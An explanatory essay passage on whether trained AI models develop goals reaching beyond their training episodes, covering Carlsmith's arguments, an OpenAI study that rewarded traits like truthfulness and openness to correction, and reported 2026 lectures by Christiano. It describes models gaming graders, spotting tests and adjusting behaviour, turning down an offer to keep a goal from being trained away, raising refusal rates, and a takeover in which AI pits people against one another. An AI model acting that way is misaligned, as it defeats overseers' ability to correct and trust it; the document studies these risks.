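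Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt this. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect gold coins and counts them after ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within those ten minutes or over all time. If it never has to give up coins now to get more later, both goals earn the same reward, and training doesn't directly favour the shorter-term one. Carlsmith also suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. For example, a model that has learned to solve the maths problem it is given may still care about that problem after its five minutes have run out.

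Training does discourage a longer-term goal when pursuing it lowers reward. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get no marks. A developer can also deliberately test whether a model's goal extends beyond the episode. For example, the model could be offered a machine that costs three coins and will make thirty the next day. A model whose goal is to gain coins over all time would buy the machine and finish the ten minutes three coins short, so training would make the purchase less likely. Carlsmith thinks this will often work early on. It may stop working once a model understands that it is in training, because the model could then turn down the machine to keep its goal from being trained away.

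Carlsmith's example of the company goes further, because pursuing the longer-term goal there can earn the model more reward. The company gives quick rewards for actions that look good for long-term profit. The model might learn to produce whatever impresses its overseers, but that stops being the best policy if they are good enough at telling real prospects from ones that only look good. Similarly, in the boiler example, if raters knew enough about heating, the easiest way to please them could be to work out what would happen to the household.

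A model trained on text still might not care about the effects of its replies. Carlsmith also describes a model that values honesty as a property of its replies and doesn't care what they lead to. That model would be following something like a rule, and it could get excellent ratings.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

The OpenAI study tested how far a reward on text can change a model's behaviour beyond the training tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits they wanted a model to have, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. They had a language model write realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good reply, in twelve areas such as health, law and engineering. The people in these conversations were fictional, so no real patient or engineer received the replies.

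They then replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had used the same computing power on the ordinary mixture alone. Two further runs tested possible explanations:

| What made up the 5% | What the reward favoured | Result against the ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in many areas | The beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 separate tests, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
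| Health conversations only | The beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| Conversations in many areas | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests |

In the bottom row, which matters most here, rewarding the traits brought significant improvements on seven of the 10 tests. The conversations were the same as in the top row and only the scoring differed, so the gains came from what the reward favoured.

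Some of the replies look like concern for what happens to the user. In one test, a user says they are stopping a benzodiazepine (a sedative) that week and just wants some calming films to watch. The model trained on the ordinary mixture lists films and suggests checking in with someone if the user feels rough. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely, and then suggests films.

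When a prompt told each model to act as a bad medical adviser, the trait-trained model's average score on five health tests also fell less, by 0.12 compared with 0.25 for the other model. A prompt to act as a helpful adviser improved both models by about the same amount.

Part of the gain may come from caution. The trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, up from 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused.

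The study is good evidence that a reward on text can teach a model to write replies that take account of effects on people, but it can't establish that the model forecasts those effects and chooses its replies accordingly. The warning about seizures could come from a forecast, or from a habit of adding warnings when someone mentions a dangerous drug. The transfer from health to other areas is evidence against very narrow habits, since a habit about drug names wouldn't make a model cheat less on coding tasks. But a general tendency towards honesty could explain much of that transfer, and Carlsmith's model was honest without caring about consequences.

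### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening of the first lecture, in which Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and people can no longer stop them.

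The worry about grading is that training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and some of that behaviour scores well without helping anyone. This worry requires the selection process to be consequentialist, but not the evaluation. It arises because scores don't always match real effects, so it would be smaller if rewards captured everything a reply did to people.

The takeover is different because it needs a consequentialist agent. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano on how a system working against human control could recruit allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another. A system could hardly do that without forecasting how people would react, though it wouldn't need a consequentialist ethical theory, or any ethics at all.

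Evidence for that kind of agent has to come from how models behave. Christiano said in the lectures that systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they predict the evaluator is looking for. This is more worrying than a high score alone, because it involves predicting another party's judgement, but it could still be a learned response to anything that resembles a test. A model that games its graders out of habit could give many people bad advice, but to take over, it would also have to plan for what happens after the grading.
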